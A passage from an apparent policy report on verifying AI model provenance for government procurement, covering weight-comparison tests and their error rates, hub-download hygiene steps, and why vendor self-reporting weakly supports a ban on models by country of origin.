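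Comparing weights can also give an answer that is correct but legally unhelpful. For DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama, it would identify an American model as the ancestor, although DeepSeek developed and released them. A match also doesn't by itself show which of two related models came first, so a reviewer could mistake the derivative for the original.

Error rates would matter a great deal if officials used such tests to enforce a ban. As an invented example, suppose an agency checks 1,000 AI products, of which 40 contain a banned developer's weights, and its test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The agency would correctly flag 36 products and miss four, but it would also wrongly flag 48, so more than half of its accusations would be false. A match is a good reason to ask for a vendor's training records and examine them before deciding whether to cancel a contract.

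### Two uses of provenance

Hub records work well as protection against tampering between the developer and the agency, provided that staff use them properly. An engineer who wants a particular model can take these steps, two of which Saraf and Balassiano also recommend:

- Follow a link to the hub from the developer's own website, and ignore search results, download counts and likes.
- Request an exact version by its commit identifier, so that a later change to the page has no effect.
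- Compare the file's hash with one that the developer has published elsewhere, if there is one.
- Scan the files, then store a copy on the agency's own systems and install only from that copy.

These steps would have defeated the look-alike pages and most of the re-registered names described above. They take little effort, work for a model from any country, and give an agency something concrete to record under SR-4, NIST's control on provenance. However, they can't reveal poisoning that took place during training.

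The same records are a weak basis for enforcing a ban by origin. An official can easily identify Alibaba's own releases, but to trace a derivative they must rely on a voluntary statement from the person with the most to lose by making it. Such statements were reasonably trustworthy when they had no consequences. Once a vendor can lose federal customers by making an honest entry, some vendors will leave the field blank or keep the model off the hub, and the ban would most affect those who disclosed.

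Agencies would do better to require a signed vendor statement identifying the exact starting file, including its hash, and to reserve the right to have a tester compare the weights. A tester can check a claim that the vendor started with a particular American model by making one comparison. A claim that a product contains nothing Chinese is much harder to check, because the tester would have to rule out every Chinese model, and even that would not rule out a model used only to generate training answers.
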